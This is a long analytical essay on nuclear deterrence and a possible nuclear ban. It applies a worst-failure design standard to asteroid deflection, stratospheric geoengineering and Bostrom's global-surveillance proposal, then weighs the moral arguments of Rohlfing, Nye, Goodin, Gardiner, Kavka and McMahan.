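An agency that could stop a great power from rearming would need enormous power and might itself become a tyranny. In *Bounding Power*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney (2007) argues that people are insecure under both anarchy, where nothing restrains a violent neighbour, and hierarchy, where nothing restrains the ruler. He calls the alternative "negarchy", an order whose members bind each other so that none, including the central authority, can overpower the rest.

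Deudney thinks that the area over which people need such an order depends on how far and how fast violence can travel. City walls once gave enough protection, and later large states did. Nuclear weapons can destroy any country from the other side of the world within an hour, so he concludes that a system of separate states can no longer protect its people. He wants governments to restrain each other through deep arms control and shared institutions, without creating a world state that has overwhelming force of its own.

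His historical model is the United States between 1787 and 1861. The states had joined a union but kept their own militias, while the federal government had only a small army and divided its powers among separate branches. The example is relevant to a nuclear ban because the states followed common rules while armed force stayed dispersed among them. But the arrangement ended in a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people, after the states disagreed about slavery and some tried to leave.

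Applied to a ban, his theory favours an agency with many inspectors and no bombs. Separate bodies would own the nuclear material, inspect the plants and decide on punishment, so that nobody could take over the system by capturing one office. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants similarly proposed spreading the plants among countries and leaving safe activities in national hands. Perkovich and Acton discuss an internationally controlled nuclear force as a possible hedge against cheating, but that would give the centre the weapons its members had given up. Dividing the agency makes it safer because many people can block it, but it also makes it slower, and in a breakout each delay would give the violator more weapons.

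The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which has been in force since 2021 but which no nuclear-armed state has joined, allows a member to withdraw after twelve months' notice. If the member is in an armed conflict when the notice period ends, it stays bound until the conflict is over. This rule is evidently meant to prevent wartime rearmament, but the treaty has no means of enforcing it.

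### The argument in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, members of the ban treaty made their case on national security grounds. A report that Austria coordinated for their meeting in New York argued that deterrence endangers countries that never agreed to it, because the effects of a nuclear war would reach them too. This is close to Rohlfing's reasoning, and it applies to any country that imports food. Lewis-Jones's argument, also from 2025, that nuclear weapons have become part of some states' identity helps to explain why nuclear-armed countries have not been persuaded.

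As allies lost confidence in American protection, other writers called for more nuclear-armed states. In *Foreign Affairs* in November 2025, Moritz Graefrath and Mark Raymond argued that the United States should encourage Canada, Germany and Japan to acquire nuclear weapons, because stable democracies could use them to defend the international order. Their proposal might deter some attacks on those countries, but it would add three arsenals to a system that already fails the design standard.

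The same loss of confidence could undermine a badly managed move towards a ban. In Brookings' *The Vision of Nuclear Disarmament* (2010), Michael O'Hanlon, a self-described sceptic who does not oppose abolition, warned that Turkey, Saudi Arabia, Japan or Taiwan might build their own weapons if they concluded that the United States no longer took their defence seriously. A campaign for abolition could then start a wave of proliferation. The draft specification covers the transition as well as the finished system, so this would count as a failure of the ban. That is a reason to settle how allies will be protected before the last weapons are eliminated.

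### The verdict on a ban

A ban on nuclear weapons would do better than deterrence, but whether it would meet the standard is unproven. A violator's first weapons could not ruin civilisation through direct deaths and crop losses alone, and anyone would need months or years to build enough weapons to do so, whereas under deterrence those weapons are ready now. However, nobody can show that fewer than 1 per cent of breakouts would lead to a large nuclear war, or that states would restore a ban after it collapsed.

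Designers could improve a nuclear ban's chances of meeting the standard by planning for its failure. They could remove bomb material from national control and dismantle the factories, which would slow any race to rearm. They could also decide what other countries may do if one cheats. In a 2012 paper for Brookings, O'Hanlon asks for clear rules on when major powers could rearm after a violation. Combined with Schelling's idea of an inspected rearmament agreement, such rules could permit each threatened country only a handful of weapons. If the ban collapsed, the world would then have very small arsenals instead of today's. But this would work only if countries kept to the limit during the crisis that had just destroyed the ban.

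## Protective systems against other dangers

Rohlfing wrote the design standard with nuclear weapons in mind. If it makes sense only for them, it may be little more than an objection to weapons. This section therefore applies it to three systems that would protect people without threatening anyone: asteroid deflection, artificial cooling of the planet, and worldwide surveillance to prevent mass destruction. None of the writers discussed below applied Rohlfing's standard to these systems. The verdicts are this report's, based on the same draft specification that nuclear deterrence fails.

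### The deflection dilemma

In 1994, as a comet approached Jupiter, some American weapons scientists were considering how to protect the Earth from asteroids with nuclear explosives. In *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994), Carl Sagan, who had proposed small nuclear arsenals in 1983, and the astronomer Steven Ostro objected that anyone who can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth can also steer a harmless one into it. According to the magazine Skeptic, Sagan called this the asteroid deflection dilemma. He compared it to the story of Camarina, the ancient Sicilian city whose people drained a marsh to improve their health and so opened the way for the enemies who destroyed them.

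The two astronomers estimated that an asteroid about 1.5 kilometres wide would release as much energy as 100,000 megatons of TNT, end farming and probably kill more than a billion people. Such impacts happen once every few hundred thousand years, so the chance of one in the next century is one in a few thousand. They called the annual probability of misuse unknown but "probably much higher". They had no data for this, but pointed out that Hitler ordered the destruction of his own country in 1945, and that people like him sometimes come to power.

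To use deflection technology as a weapon, an attacker would need a large asteroid that already passed close to the Earth. Explosions totalling only about 60 megatons would be enough to make one candidate, 1991 OA, hit the Earth in 2070. Of the 100 or so large asteroids that astronomers then knew of, perhaps one a century came close enough to use. If they mapped nearly all of the estimated 2,000, an attacker might have to wait only a few years. Sagan and Ostro still supported a survey, because it was cheap and would probably give decades of warning. They wanted governments to postpone developing deflection technology until someone found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth.

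The argument for waiting has become stronger. Suppose deflection could remove all of the natural risk, and that risk was one in 5,000 a century. The technology would do more harm than good if it brought a chance of misuse higher than that. But Ord reported in *The Precipice* that astronomers had found about 95 per cent of asteroids between one and ten kilometres wide, and he put the chance of such an impact in the next century at about one in 120,000. On that figure, a much smaller chance of misuse would outweigh the benefit. Ord considered a self-inflicted impact extremely unlikely, but thought it might still be the bigger risk.

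Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* disputes that misuse is a serious danger in the near term. A version on the EA Forum, *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, argues that asteroids would make poor weapons for most states, especially major military powers. (An SSSB is a small solar system body, such as an asteroid or comet.) The post also argues that defenders might be able to push the asteroid away again, but accepts that these protections could weaken over longer periods.

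The first reply, that asteroids make poor weapons, matters under a survival-chance standard because it means an attack is less likely. Under the design standard, the inspector assumes the attack has happened, so only the second reply helps. Defenders would have to stop at least 99 in 100 such attacks to meet the draft limit, and nobody has ever moved an asteroid of that size. They would also need the deflection equipment ready in advance, which would give more people the chance to misuse it.

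Misuse counts as a failure here, as a deliberate launch does for deterrence, even if the attacker's rockets and explosives work perfectly.

### What the deflection tests changed

On 26 September 2022, NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one and posed no threat to Earth. The impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit, which had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes, by 33 minutes, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026). DART showed that people can move a small asteroid without nuclear explosives.

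The European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft has since reached Dimorphos, and its team presented first findings in November 2026. Business Today's *NASA’s asteroid crash test left a crater* reports that the crater is almost as large as the asteroid, which now tumbles chaotically. Over six months, Hera's team will measure the asteroid's mass and work out how efficiently the collision transferred momentum, so scientists can better predict the next deflection.

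Better predictions would help an attacker more than a defender, because an attacker has to steer the asteroid into a small target, while a defender succeeds if it misses the Earth on any side. Sagan and Ostro accepted that hitting the Earth was harder than missing it, but did not think it was harder by orders of magnitude.

The test also suggests how to limit the damage. An asteroid 1.5 kilometres wide has about a thousand times the mass of one 150 metres wide, if both are equally dense, so the same collision would change its speed by only a thousandth as much. A government could therefore build spacecraft that can deflect small asteroids without building any that can move large ones. An asteroid the size of Dimorphos could destroy a city, which would be a terrible crime but far below the draft threshold. A large asteroid would kill enough people to exceed the threshold, and dust in the stratosphere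 would darken and cool most of the Earth, as soot might after a nuclear war. The time civilisation would take to recover is as uncertain as it is for a nuclear war.

A system limited in this way would probably meet the standard for the harm it could cause. A patient attacker could still launch many spacecraft at one asteroid, so inspectors would have to limit the size of the fleet as well as the power of each collision. The system would give little protection against a large comet from the outer solar system, which might arrive with only a few months' warning. Sagan and Ostro thought a defence against such comets was too expensive for civilisation at the time and would bring risks that were even less acceptable.

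### Cooling the planet and stopping suddenly

Aircraft could cool the planet by spraying the stratosphere with particles that reflect a little sunlight back into space. Researchers call this stratospheric aerosol injection, a form of solar geoengineering. The particles would offset warming without removing the greenhouse gases that cause it, and they would fall out within a few years, so crews would have to keep replacing them. If spraying stopped, the temperature would rise quickly towards the level it would have reached without the particles, an effect known as termination shock.

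*Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) cites simulations in which the temperature rises by about 2 °C in the decade after spraying stops, ten times the rate of warming when the paper was published. *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018) answers that most modellers had studied only the worst case, in which particles hide many decades of warming and spraying then stops suddenly and permanently. It argues that termination shock occurs only if the particles are providing a lot of cooling, spraying stops suddenly, and it stays stopped for many months.

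The first condition gives a rough limit on safe cooling. After a sudden change in the energy reaching the Earth, about half of the eventual warming happens within ten years. Parker and Irvine treat 0.2 °C of extra warming a decade as the acceptable maximum, so an abrupt stop should be tolerable if the particles were providing no more than 0.4 °C of cooling. By the same rule, the simulated warming of 2 °C a decade would require the particles to have been masking about 4 °C. A larger programme could end safely if governments phased it out over about 50 years for each degree of cooling.

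The third condition gives people time to restart. A month after spraying stopped, 92 per cent of the particles would still be in the stratosphere, and more than half would remain after eight months. The oceans would slow the warming further. A terrorist group would therefore have to disable hundreds of aircraft at many airfields and then prevent anyone from replacing them for months. A cyberattack might disable all the aircraft at once, but another country with spare aircraft could take over.

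Parker and Irvine also calculate that only an enormous disaster would make the system unaffordable. If it costs $50 billion to build and $12.5 billion a year to run, world output would have to fall by more than 90 per cent before restarting it cost the twenty largest economies more than 1 per cent of their remaining output. By comparison, the Second World War cut European output by about a fifth. Parker and Irvine conclude that backup equipment in several countries would protect the system against everything except a global catastrophe.

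Baum and his colleagues worry that a global catastrophe, such as a pandemic or nuclear war, could destroy the industry and government that keep the aircraft flying, leaving the survivors to face rapid warming. The survivors would have to farm without fuel, fertiliser, trade or climate scientists to advise them on what to plant. A crop that suits a region one year might fail there a few years later. After a nuclear war, soot could first cool the planet sharply, and the temperature could then rise rapidly once the soot and the particles had disappeared. Baum and his colleagues could not rule out human extinction, but they described their account as exploratory.

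The two papers agree that a catastrophe on this scale could stop the spraying, and that termination shock could make the catastrophe worse. Parker and Irvine argue that survivors would also suffer from losing farming and health care, and nobody takes that as a reason to give those up. But farming has no substitute, while governments can still choose how much they rely on artificial cooling.

Backup aircraft don't help meet the design standard, because they make a long stop much less likely without reducing the damage if one happens. The draft specification requires the inspector to assume that the whole system collapses, including the backups.

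The inspector should then count only the damage added when the cooling system stops. In an invented example, a pandemic severe enough to ground every aircraft has a 50 per cent chance of exceeding the damage threshold by itself, and a 60 per cent chance if rapid warming follows. The stop therefore adds ten percentage points, ten times the draft limit. The real addition could be smaller because, as Baum and colleagues point out, a society spared the effects of climate change might be stronger when the pandemic arrived.

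The fastest warming would come in the first decade, but some of its effects could last much longer. *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* lists the collapse of a major system of Atlantic currents and the release of carbon from thawing permafrost among the possible consequences. (SRM, or solar radiation management, is another name for solar geoengineering.) The paper also notes that researchers still disagree about how serious and manageable termination shock would be.

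Limiting the amount of cooling would reduce this damage. If governments never used particles to offset more than about 0.4 °C of warming, even a permanent stop would add only about 0.2 °C in the next ten years. Such a system could probably meet the standard, but nobody could show that a system offsetting several degrees did, however many spare aircraft it had. The smaller programme would still be useful, since half a degree considerably affects heatwaves, coral reefs and tropical farming, but governments would have to deal with the rest of the warming by cutting emissions.

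Governments could also stop the cooling on purpose. Parker and Irvine think that few would want a sudden stop, and that none could impose one if several countries were able to continue spraying. *Stopping solar geoengineering through technical means* (Parker, Horton and Keith, 2018) examines whether a state could counter the cooling anyway, by deliberately warming the planet or neutralising the particles. The threat of such action might deter a country from starting to cool the planet alone, but it could also make international politics less stable.

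Parker and Irvine acknowledge that spreading the equipment among powerful countries has another drawback. If the cooling caused droughts in a poor region, people there might be unable to stop it. The aircraft would still fly on schedule and keep the average temperature on target, but the cooling would harm people who had no say in it.

### Bostrom's case for worldwide surveillance

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not have kept the secret for long or confiscated all the glass and metal.

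Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

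If such a weapon became easy to make, threats of punishment would not be enough. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use it regardless of the consequences. In a world of eight billion, that is at least 8,000 people. Even if police stopped 99 per cent of them, the rest would destroy about 80 cities if each destroyed one. He therefore considers surveillance extensive enough to stop almost everyone who tried.

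He illustrates it with a "High-tech Panopticon", where everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software classifies what people are doing and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He suggests a cost of $140 per person a year, which comes to about $1.1 trillion a year for eight billion people. Every country would have to take part, because one that refused could shelter an attacker. He therefore also wants global governance strong enough to make states comply.

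Waiting for the danger to appear might not work here as it does for asteroids. Somebody could publish a method of mass destruction tomorrow, and governments might have only hours or days to respond, while a surveillance system would take years to build. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a system of total control that a future ruler would only have to switch on. He also argues that building it carefully in calm times could prevent a more dangerous project during a crisis. He presents this as one consideration in favour of surveillance and makes no overall judgement.

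### A tyranny that lasts

The worst failure of this system would be a ruler using it to find dissidents instead of bomb-makers. It would not look like a failure to the engineers, because the cameras would work, the software would identify its targets correctly, and no city would be blown up. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion. He adds that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never permit the experiments that could show people a better way to live.

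Such a regime could last far longer than past tyrannies. Foreign armies ended Nazi Germany after twelve years, and the Soviet Union, which competed with richer and freer countries, lasted about seventy. A world government would have no foreign rivals, and total surveillance would make it very hard to organise a revolt or a coup. Rulers would still die, but they could pass the system on to successors. A permanent tyranny could be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense even if it killed no one.

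This exposes a gap in the draft specification, whose damage threshold covers deaths, food and essential services. A world dictatorship that kept people alive, fed and supplied with essential services would not cross it. Bostrom's definition of devastation has the same gap, because it requires harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity or the loss of half the world's output for more than ten years. The specification therefore needs another threshold, such as most of humanity living for more than ten years under a single authority that they can neither remove nor escape. Many people live under dictatorships today, but other governments can still criticise their rulers and take in refugees.

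Bostrom suggests reducing the danger through "structured transparency". Several independent bodies would have to agree before the system could operate, and officials would see only the information they needed. If five bodies each had a 10 per cent chance of falling under a tyrant's control, and these chances were independent, the chance of losing all five would be one in 100,000. But the chances may not be independent, because one coup could capture all five. Divided control makes the failure less likely but does not reduce its worst consequences.

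To limit those consequences, designers would have to build a system that could not control whole populations, whoever ran it. Some of Bostrom's more modest proposals come close to this. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories no longer needed their own synthesis machines, and governments could check the staff of certain laboratories. A tyrant who seized these controls could obstruct biological research, but could not listen to everyone's conversations. These measures could therefore meet the standard, whereas the worldwide panopticon fails it because nobody could show that fewer than 1 per cent of captures would lead to a lasting tyranny. But the narrower measures would not protect against a weapon that people could make from glass, metal and a battery.

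### The danger left by refusal

A government that refuses to build any of these systems cannot misuse them, but the danger they would guard against remains. The inspector already records the harm that a system fails to prevent, and should also record the harm that results from a decision to have no system.

Going without a defence against large asteroids carries little risk, since the survey has found most of them and will probably give decades of warning. Refusing to cool the planet is riskier, because the warming is already happening. Baum and colleagues base the decision on whether a global catastrophe is more likely with the particles or from climate change alone. They conclude that their scenario strengthens the case for cutting emissions, which reduces both the original danger and the amount of cooling anyone might want.

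The choice about surveillance is harder because nobody knows whether the danger exists. Suppose there were a 5 per cent chance this century that somebody would invent an easy means of mass destruction and that it would ruin civilisation, and that total surveillance would remove nine tenths of that risk. If lasting tyranny counted as an equal catastrophe, surveillance would meet a survival-chance standard as long as it brought less than a 4.5 per cent chance of such tyranny. It would fail the design standard even at 1 per cent, because the probability of tyranny doesn't count under that standard. But if the invention did appear, the present system of separate states and limited policing would fail too. Governments could then use the design standard to look for a narrower defence, but if they couldn't find one, they would need some other way to choose between the failing systems.

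## The moral argument for limiting the worst failure

Governments need a reason to adopt a test that their own weapons would fail, and the reason Rohlfing offers is moral. She does not set it out formally, but her 2023 essay contains an argument with five premises:

1. The present generation owes later generations the continuation of civilisation.
2. No benefit to states justifies imposing a risk of its collapse.
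3. Any security system can fail if states keep it for long enough.
4. A failure of nuclear deterrence could bring civilisation down.
5. States can build a security system that has no such failure.

If all five premises are true, states ought to replace nuclear deterrence. The last premise is necessary because nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If every available system could bring civilisation down, they would all violate a rule against imposing that risk, and governments couldn't use the rule to choose between them.

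### The duty to later generations

Rohlfing takes this duty from Nye. The non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous in the 1980s, makes the duty harder for philosophers to explain. A nuclear war would change which people met and when they had children, so within a few generations everyone alive would be someone who would never have been born without the war. A woman born among the ruins in 2200 could not say that the war had made her worse off, because without it she would not exist.

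One reply is that the war would also harm billions of people already alive, including children who would spend most of their lives in its aftermath. That harm is enough to condemn decades of disruption. For disruption that lasts centuries, the premise also depends on the claim that a world of bad lives is worse than a world of good ones, even if different people live them. Most people already accept this. They would think it wrong to bury waste that will poison a town in three hundred years, even though the decision might affect who is born there.

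McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, defends the stronger claim that ensuring future generations exist is of the utmost moral importance. Rohlfing's argument does not depend on this claim, because most collapses would leave survivors who would have descendants.

Nuclear weapons also raise a question of fairness between generations. People sometimes call them a Faustian bargain, in which states lower the risk of war but accept terrible destruction if one breaks out. The political scientist Matthew Rendall finds the bargain odd. Faust enjoyed his reward and then suffered for it himself, but if the optimists are right that the weapons make war very unlikely, the people who enjoy the nuclear peace may well die before the destruction comes. At Rohlfing's estimated risk of half a per cent a year, a president who serves eight years has a 96 per cent chance of leaving office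 without a nuclear catastrophe, but the chance of getting through 200 years without one is only 37 per cent. A policy can therefore look safe to every leader who continues it and still be a bad risk for their successors.

### Imposing a risk of collapse

Taken literally, the claim that no benefit justifies imposing a risk of collapse is too strong. A peace treaty might humiliate a general, who might then stage a coup and start a nuclear war. Refusing to sign the treaty might also lead to war. A government forbidden to impose any risk of collapse, however small, would therefore have no permissible option. More generally, Nye calls risk an unavoidable part of human life.

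A defender of Rohlfing can narrow the premise and argue that no benefit justifies keeping a system if one of its credible failures could bring civilisation down. This version no longer forbids everything, but it still applies to deterrence. Governments that practise deterrence build the means of mass destruction on purpose, keep them ready, and threaten to use them, which could end badly without any strange chain of events. The draft specification already works this way, since it lets an inspector ignore very remote events and allows a conditional severity of up to 1 per cent.

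The theologian Paul Ramsey gave a reason to think some benefits should not count. As Nye recounts, he likened deterrence to tying babies to the bumpers of cars to slow the traffic and save lives. Most people would refuse to do this even if it meant fewer deaths. Nye answers that the comparison is inaccurate, because nuclear anxiety does not make citizens today suffer as those babies would. But it would still be wrong to tie a baby there if she slept through the whole journey and felt no anxiety. Nye could say instead that the babies run the risk for other people's benefit, while citizens of nuclear-armed states share in the peace that deterrence may provide.

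That answer does not cover people who gain little from deterrence and never agreed to it. Weiner (2023), in *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence*, argues that if avoiding annihilation depends partly on luck, the citizens of a democracy should give informed consent to the gamble. They cannot do so, since even the president and members of Congress do not have full access to the plans for nuclear targets. In a panel discussion, Carnegie Council's *Nuclear Ethics for this Moment* (2023), she said that other countries should also take part in the debate about deterrence, because a nuclear war would harm countries outside the conflict.

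Two examples from the same discussion show what bystanders could suffer. Tatsujiro Suzuki, of the Research Center for Nuclear Weapons Abolition in Nagasaki, described a simulated war over Taiwan that involved 24 nuclear weapons, killed 2.6 million people within a year, and spread fallout as far as Southeast Asia and the South Pacific. Sagan described a 2016 White House war game in which Russia used one nuclear weapon against a NATO airbase. The most senior American officials chose to respond with nuclear strikes on Belarus, which had taken no part in the attack.

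Consent cannot be a simple veto, however, because unborn people cannot consent to anything and no defence policy has the agreement of every state. Some people in countries without nuclear weapons want nuclear-armed countries to protect them. Suzuki reported that most of the Japanese public supports both the abolition of nuclear weapons and the American nuclear guarantee. A ban could expose Japan to a greater risk of conventional attack, and many Japanese people might not consent to that.

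A more workable requirement is that a government be able to justify the risk to the people who bear it but gain least from it. A farmer in a neutral country that imports its fuel could reasonably object to deterrence if states had a less dangerous way to keep the peace, but her objection would be much weaker if they had none. The argument from consent, like the rest of Rohlfing's case, therefore depends on whether an alternative exists.

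### Impossible instead of improbable

*Nuclear disarmament as a moral certainty* (Goodin 1995, first published in 1985) is the closest philosophical precedent for the design standard. Goodin argues for making nuclear catastrophe impossible rather than merely improbable. He rejects the conventional wisdom that policymakers must learn to live with uncertainty, and quotes the Harvard Nuclear Study Group, whose members included Nye and Scott Sagan, on "reducing the likelihood of war even though we cannot remove the possibility altogether". Goodin agrees that people can go too far in seeking certainty, but replies that they should not renounce it where they can reasonably have it.

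A great advantage of certainty is that nobody has to trust an estimate. A government that relies on a low probability of war can have an estimate that is wrong by a factor of a hundred and never know. But a country with no warheads cannot launch any at short notice, whatever its leaders want.

A government can make some nuclear wars impossible for a time, but not for ever, because people could build more warheads. If the world had 50 warheads, a war with 5,000 could not happen this month. Goodin's position is therefore more useful if we specify how long such a war would remain impossible, because people could use that time to notice that something had gone wrong and try to stop it.

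### When the worst outcome may decide

Other philosophers have asked when it is reasonable to ignore probabilities and choose by the worst outcome. The simplest such rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is absurd as a general rule, because it would forbid crossing a road to collect a million pounds if there were any chance of being killed by a lorry.

In "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006), Stephen Gardiner defends maximin only under strict conditions, most of which he takes from John Rawls:

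- The people choosing have no reliable probabilities, or good reason to discount those they have.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that they can hardly accept.
- The threats they consider are realistic.

Nuclear deterrence fits most of these conditions well. The published risk estimates are unreliable, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 show that the threat is realistic. The condition about gains is harder to meet. If giving up deterrence guarantees only survival under a conqueror or amid frequent great-power wars, people care very much about doing better than that minimum. Gardiner's principle supports Rohlfing only if the alternative to deterrence is tolerable even when it turns out badly.

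In a 2010 essay on climate change, Henry Shue argues, without using maximin, that people should act against a danger before they know exact probabilities if three conditions are met. The possible loss must be massive. It must be likely enough to take seriously, because people understand how it would happen and the circumstances that would cause it are building up. And the cost of prevention must not be excessive, given the size of the loss and the other important demands on resources.

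The nuclear case plainly meets the condition about massive loss, but the evidence on likelihood is more mixed. People understand very well how a false alarm or a crisis could lead to a launch, but scientists still disagree about how much soot would follow. The end of New START and the growth of arsenals suggest that the danger is building up. A defender of deterrence would again disagree about the downsides of prevention. Research, longer decision times and emergency food have small downsides compared with the possible loss, so Shue's reasoning strongly supports them. Whether it supports giving up the last weapons depends on how many wars would follow.

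The philosopher Gregory Kavka, who wrote about the Cold War, reached a conclusion that makes him doubtful support for Rohlfing. In 1980 he described a superpower's decision about deterrence as a choice between two bad gambles. Keeping deterrence risked nuclear war, while giving it up risked domination by the rival, a lesser disaster but a more likely one. He thought that neither maximin nor expected utility could plausibly settle this choice, because nobody could reliably estimate the probabilities or the losses.

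Kavka instead proposed a disaster avoidance principle. When every option risks a disaster, a person should choose the one that makes disaster of any kind least likely. He limited the principle to cases where people can at least rank the probabilities and the disasters are all extremely bad and of roughly the same order of magnitude. He concluded that deterrence was permissible because he thought domination without it was more likely than nuclear war with it.

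His principle favours disarmament only if conquest does not count as a disaster, or if deterrence is more likely to end in nuclear war than disarmament is to end in conquest or war. The principle treats nuclear war and conquest alike, so it cannot show that a nuclear catastrophe deserves special treatment.

### The rules applied to one decision

The table below uses invented figures for a single century. A "lesser disaster" is a conventional world war or conquest by an enemy, and at most one disaster can occur per century. Expected loss is the probability of each disaster multiplied by its severity, with the severity of a lesser disaster set to 1.

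| Option | Chance of collapse | Chance of a lesser disaster | Expected loss if collapse is 3 times as bad | If 10 times as bad | If 100 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear deterrence | 5% | 10% | 0.25 | 0.60 | 5.10 |
| A ban that states could break | 1% | 40% | 0.43 | 0.50 | 1.40 |
| Disarmament that nobody could reverse | 0% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Goodin's argument favours irreversible disarmament, because only that option makes collapse impossible. Maximin also favours it, because its worst outcome, conquest or world war, is a lesser disaster than collapse. Gardiner would probably not allow maximin here, because the chance of that outcome is 60 per cent, which leaves people with a great deal to gain from the other options. Kavka's principle favours deterrence, which has a 15 per cent chance of some disaster, compared with 41 per cent for the ban and 60 per cent for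 irreversible disarmament. Shue's conditions do not settle the matter until somebody decides whether the extra wars are too much harm to accept.

Which option has the highest expected value depends on how much worse collapse is than a lesser disaster. If it is less than 7.5 times as bad, the answer is deterrence, in agreement with Kavka. If it is between 7.5 and 20 times as bad, the answer is the ban, which none of the simpler rules would recommend. If it is worse than that, the answer is irreversible disarmament, in agreement with Goodin.

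Deaths alone give a rough idea of the real ratio. The draft threshold of 800 million deaths is about three times the nearly 250 million that a war on the scale of the Second World War would kill today. The 5.3 billion people left without food by the largest war in the Xia team's models are about 21 times that 250 million. So on the invented probabilities, deterrence has the better expected value if a failure would be near the threshold, and irreversible disarmament does if a failure would be as bad as the largest war. Counting the losses of later generations would raise the ratio.

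People who calculate expected value therefore need not side with deterrence. Lackey, in *Immoral Risks*, states that the policy "stood condemned" on utilitarian grounds. Broome (2013), writing about climate change in *A small chance of disaster*, explains how expected utility can make a small chance of disaster the most important consideration in a decision. To know whether it does, he adds, people have to judge how bad the disaster would be. That is a moral judgement, and better models of soot are no substitute for it.

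McMahan offers a compromise that needs fewer numbers. He prefers the policy that makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a significantly less bad one more likely. This holds only if the rise in probability is not significantly greater than the fall and the policy has no other bad effects that outweigh the gain. In 1986 he used this rule to argue that the United States would do better to give up nuclear weapons, even if it did so alone, and rely on non-nuclear defence. In the table, moving from deterrence to the ban lowers the chance of collapse by 4 percentage points but raises the chance of a lesser disaster by 30, so his rule would not support the move. He thought the real trade-off was much more favourable. He also left open whether a minimal nuclear force would be better still.

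### The charge that an absolute limit ignores lesser wars

Suppose designers had reduced the chance of collapse under a ban to one in a million, and could eliminate the remaining risk only by making a world war 20 percentage points more likely. Someone who gives absolute priority to avoiding collapse would have to accept that trade. If a world war killed nearly 250 million people, the trade would cause about 50 million deaths in expectation. It would prevent about 8,000, even if collapse killed all eight billion people alive. Counting future generations could reverse the result, but Rohlfing would then be relying on the kind of calculation that an absolute limit is supposed to replace.

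*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* gives this charge a more formal basis. It builds on results by the philosopher Martin Peterson, who showed that certain precise versions of the precautionary principle are inconsistent with other criteria for good decisions. One of his criteria is that some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome can exactly balance a worsening of the other outcomes. Defenders of precaution had hoped to avoid this conflict because they apply the principle where nobody knows the probabilities or can compare the values at stake. The paper extends the conflict to those cases, so someone who wants an absolute limit must give up another principle that most people find plausible.

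The charge is weaker against the draft specification, which does not require zero risk. A government may choose among the systems that pass by comparing how many lesser wars each would lead to. The charge still holds where no system passes, or where the only one that does would lead to far more war than a system that narrowly fails. In these cases applying a fixed limit would be a mistake, and governments should weigh the options.

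Nye's own ethics still provide a good reason to have a limit. He counts the long-term effects of damaging rules and institutions when he weighs consequences, and he values rules as "handholds on slippery slopes". Leaders who want to keep a weapon have an incentive to believe that its chance of failure is tiny. If a low enough estimate can always justify risking catastrophic damage, they will tend to find one. A rule that limits the damage leaves them less room to argue, so it may produce better results than case-by-case calculation even though it sometimes gives the wrong answer.

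### The loss of freedom

Nye holds that the present generation should avoid large risks of losing its freedom as well as large risks of war. He warns that if one side disarmed and the other did not, it could embolden an aggressor and end up "both red and dead", conquered and then caught in a war anyway. This objection is especially strong because Rohlfing wants later generations to flourish as well as survive. An inspector who would count tyranny as a failure of worldwide surveillance should also count it as a failure if it follows from disarmament.

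McMahan answered a version of this objection during the Cold War by citing the historian Michael Howard, who expected any government that emerged in the United States after a nuclear war to be authoritarian. If Howard was right, a country that fought a nuclear war to protect its freedom would lose that freedom anyway. McMahan added that people who would rather die than live under Soviet rule could still choose death if the Soviet Union won, while people who preferred to live would have no choice in a nuclear war.

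Howard's point is a strong reply to anyone who would fight a nuclear war to stay free, but a weaker one to Nye, who expects deterrence to prevent both the war and the conquest. McMahan's second point also leaves out the children of the conquered, who would grow up without freedom and might find it hard to regain.

More importantly, Rohlfing does not ask any country to disarm alone. Under her ban, a conqueror would also have given up its nuclear weapons, and its victims could still defend themselves with conventional forces. Nye's objection is therefore about enforcement, because the danger he describes would return if one country broke the ban and the others could not respond in time.

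### Luck and the narrative of necessity

Almost everyone, including Nye, accepts that deterrence can fail. The dispute is over how to interpret its record. Weiner observes that the usual accounts of past accidents present deterrence as fail-safe, because officers kept calm and the technical safeguards worked. She thinks luck explains much of the record. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged correctly that the alarm was false. He later said they were lucky he was on shift. Weiner thinks another officer would probably have reported an attack and started a nuclear war. Her claim goes further than the evidence, since Petrov's superiors might also have hesitated, but the outcome plainly depended on his judgement.

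She has also studied how people might make this decision themselves, using a virtual-reality program she built with Moritz Kütt. The user plays the American president during a nuclear attack. In the Carnegie Council discussion, she said that users can ask any question and do anything they like, but almost everyone picks one of the nuclear options the simulated advisers present and escalates the war. Afterwards, it is often unclear whether they wanted to do this. Scott Sagan tried the program and believes he refused to attack, but he felt enormous pressure to conform. The users are volunteers in a simulation, not elected leaders, so their choices are only suggestive evidence of what a president would do.

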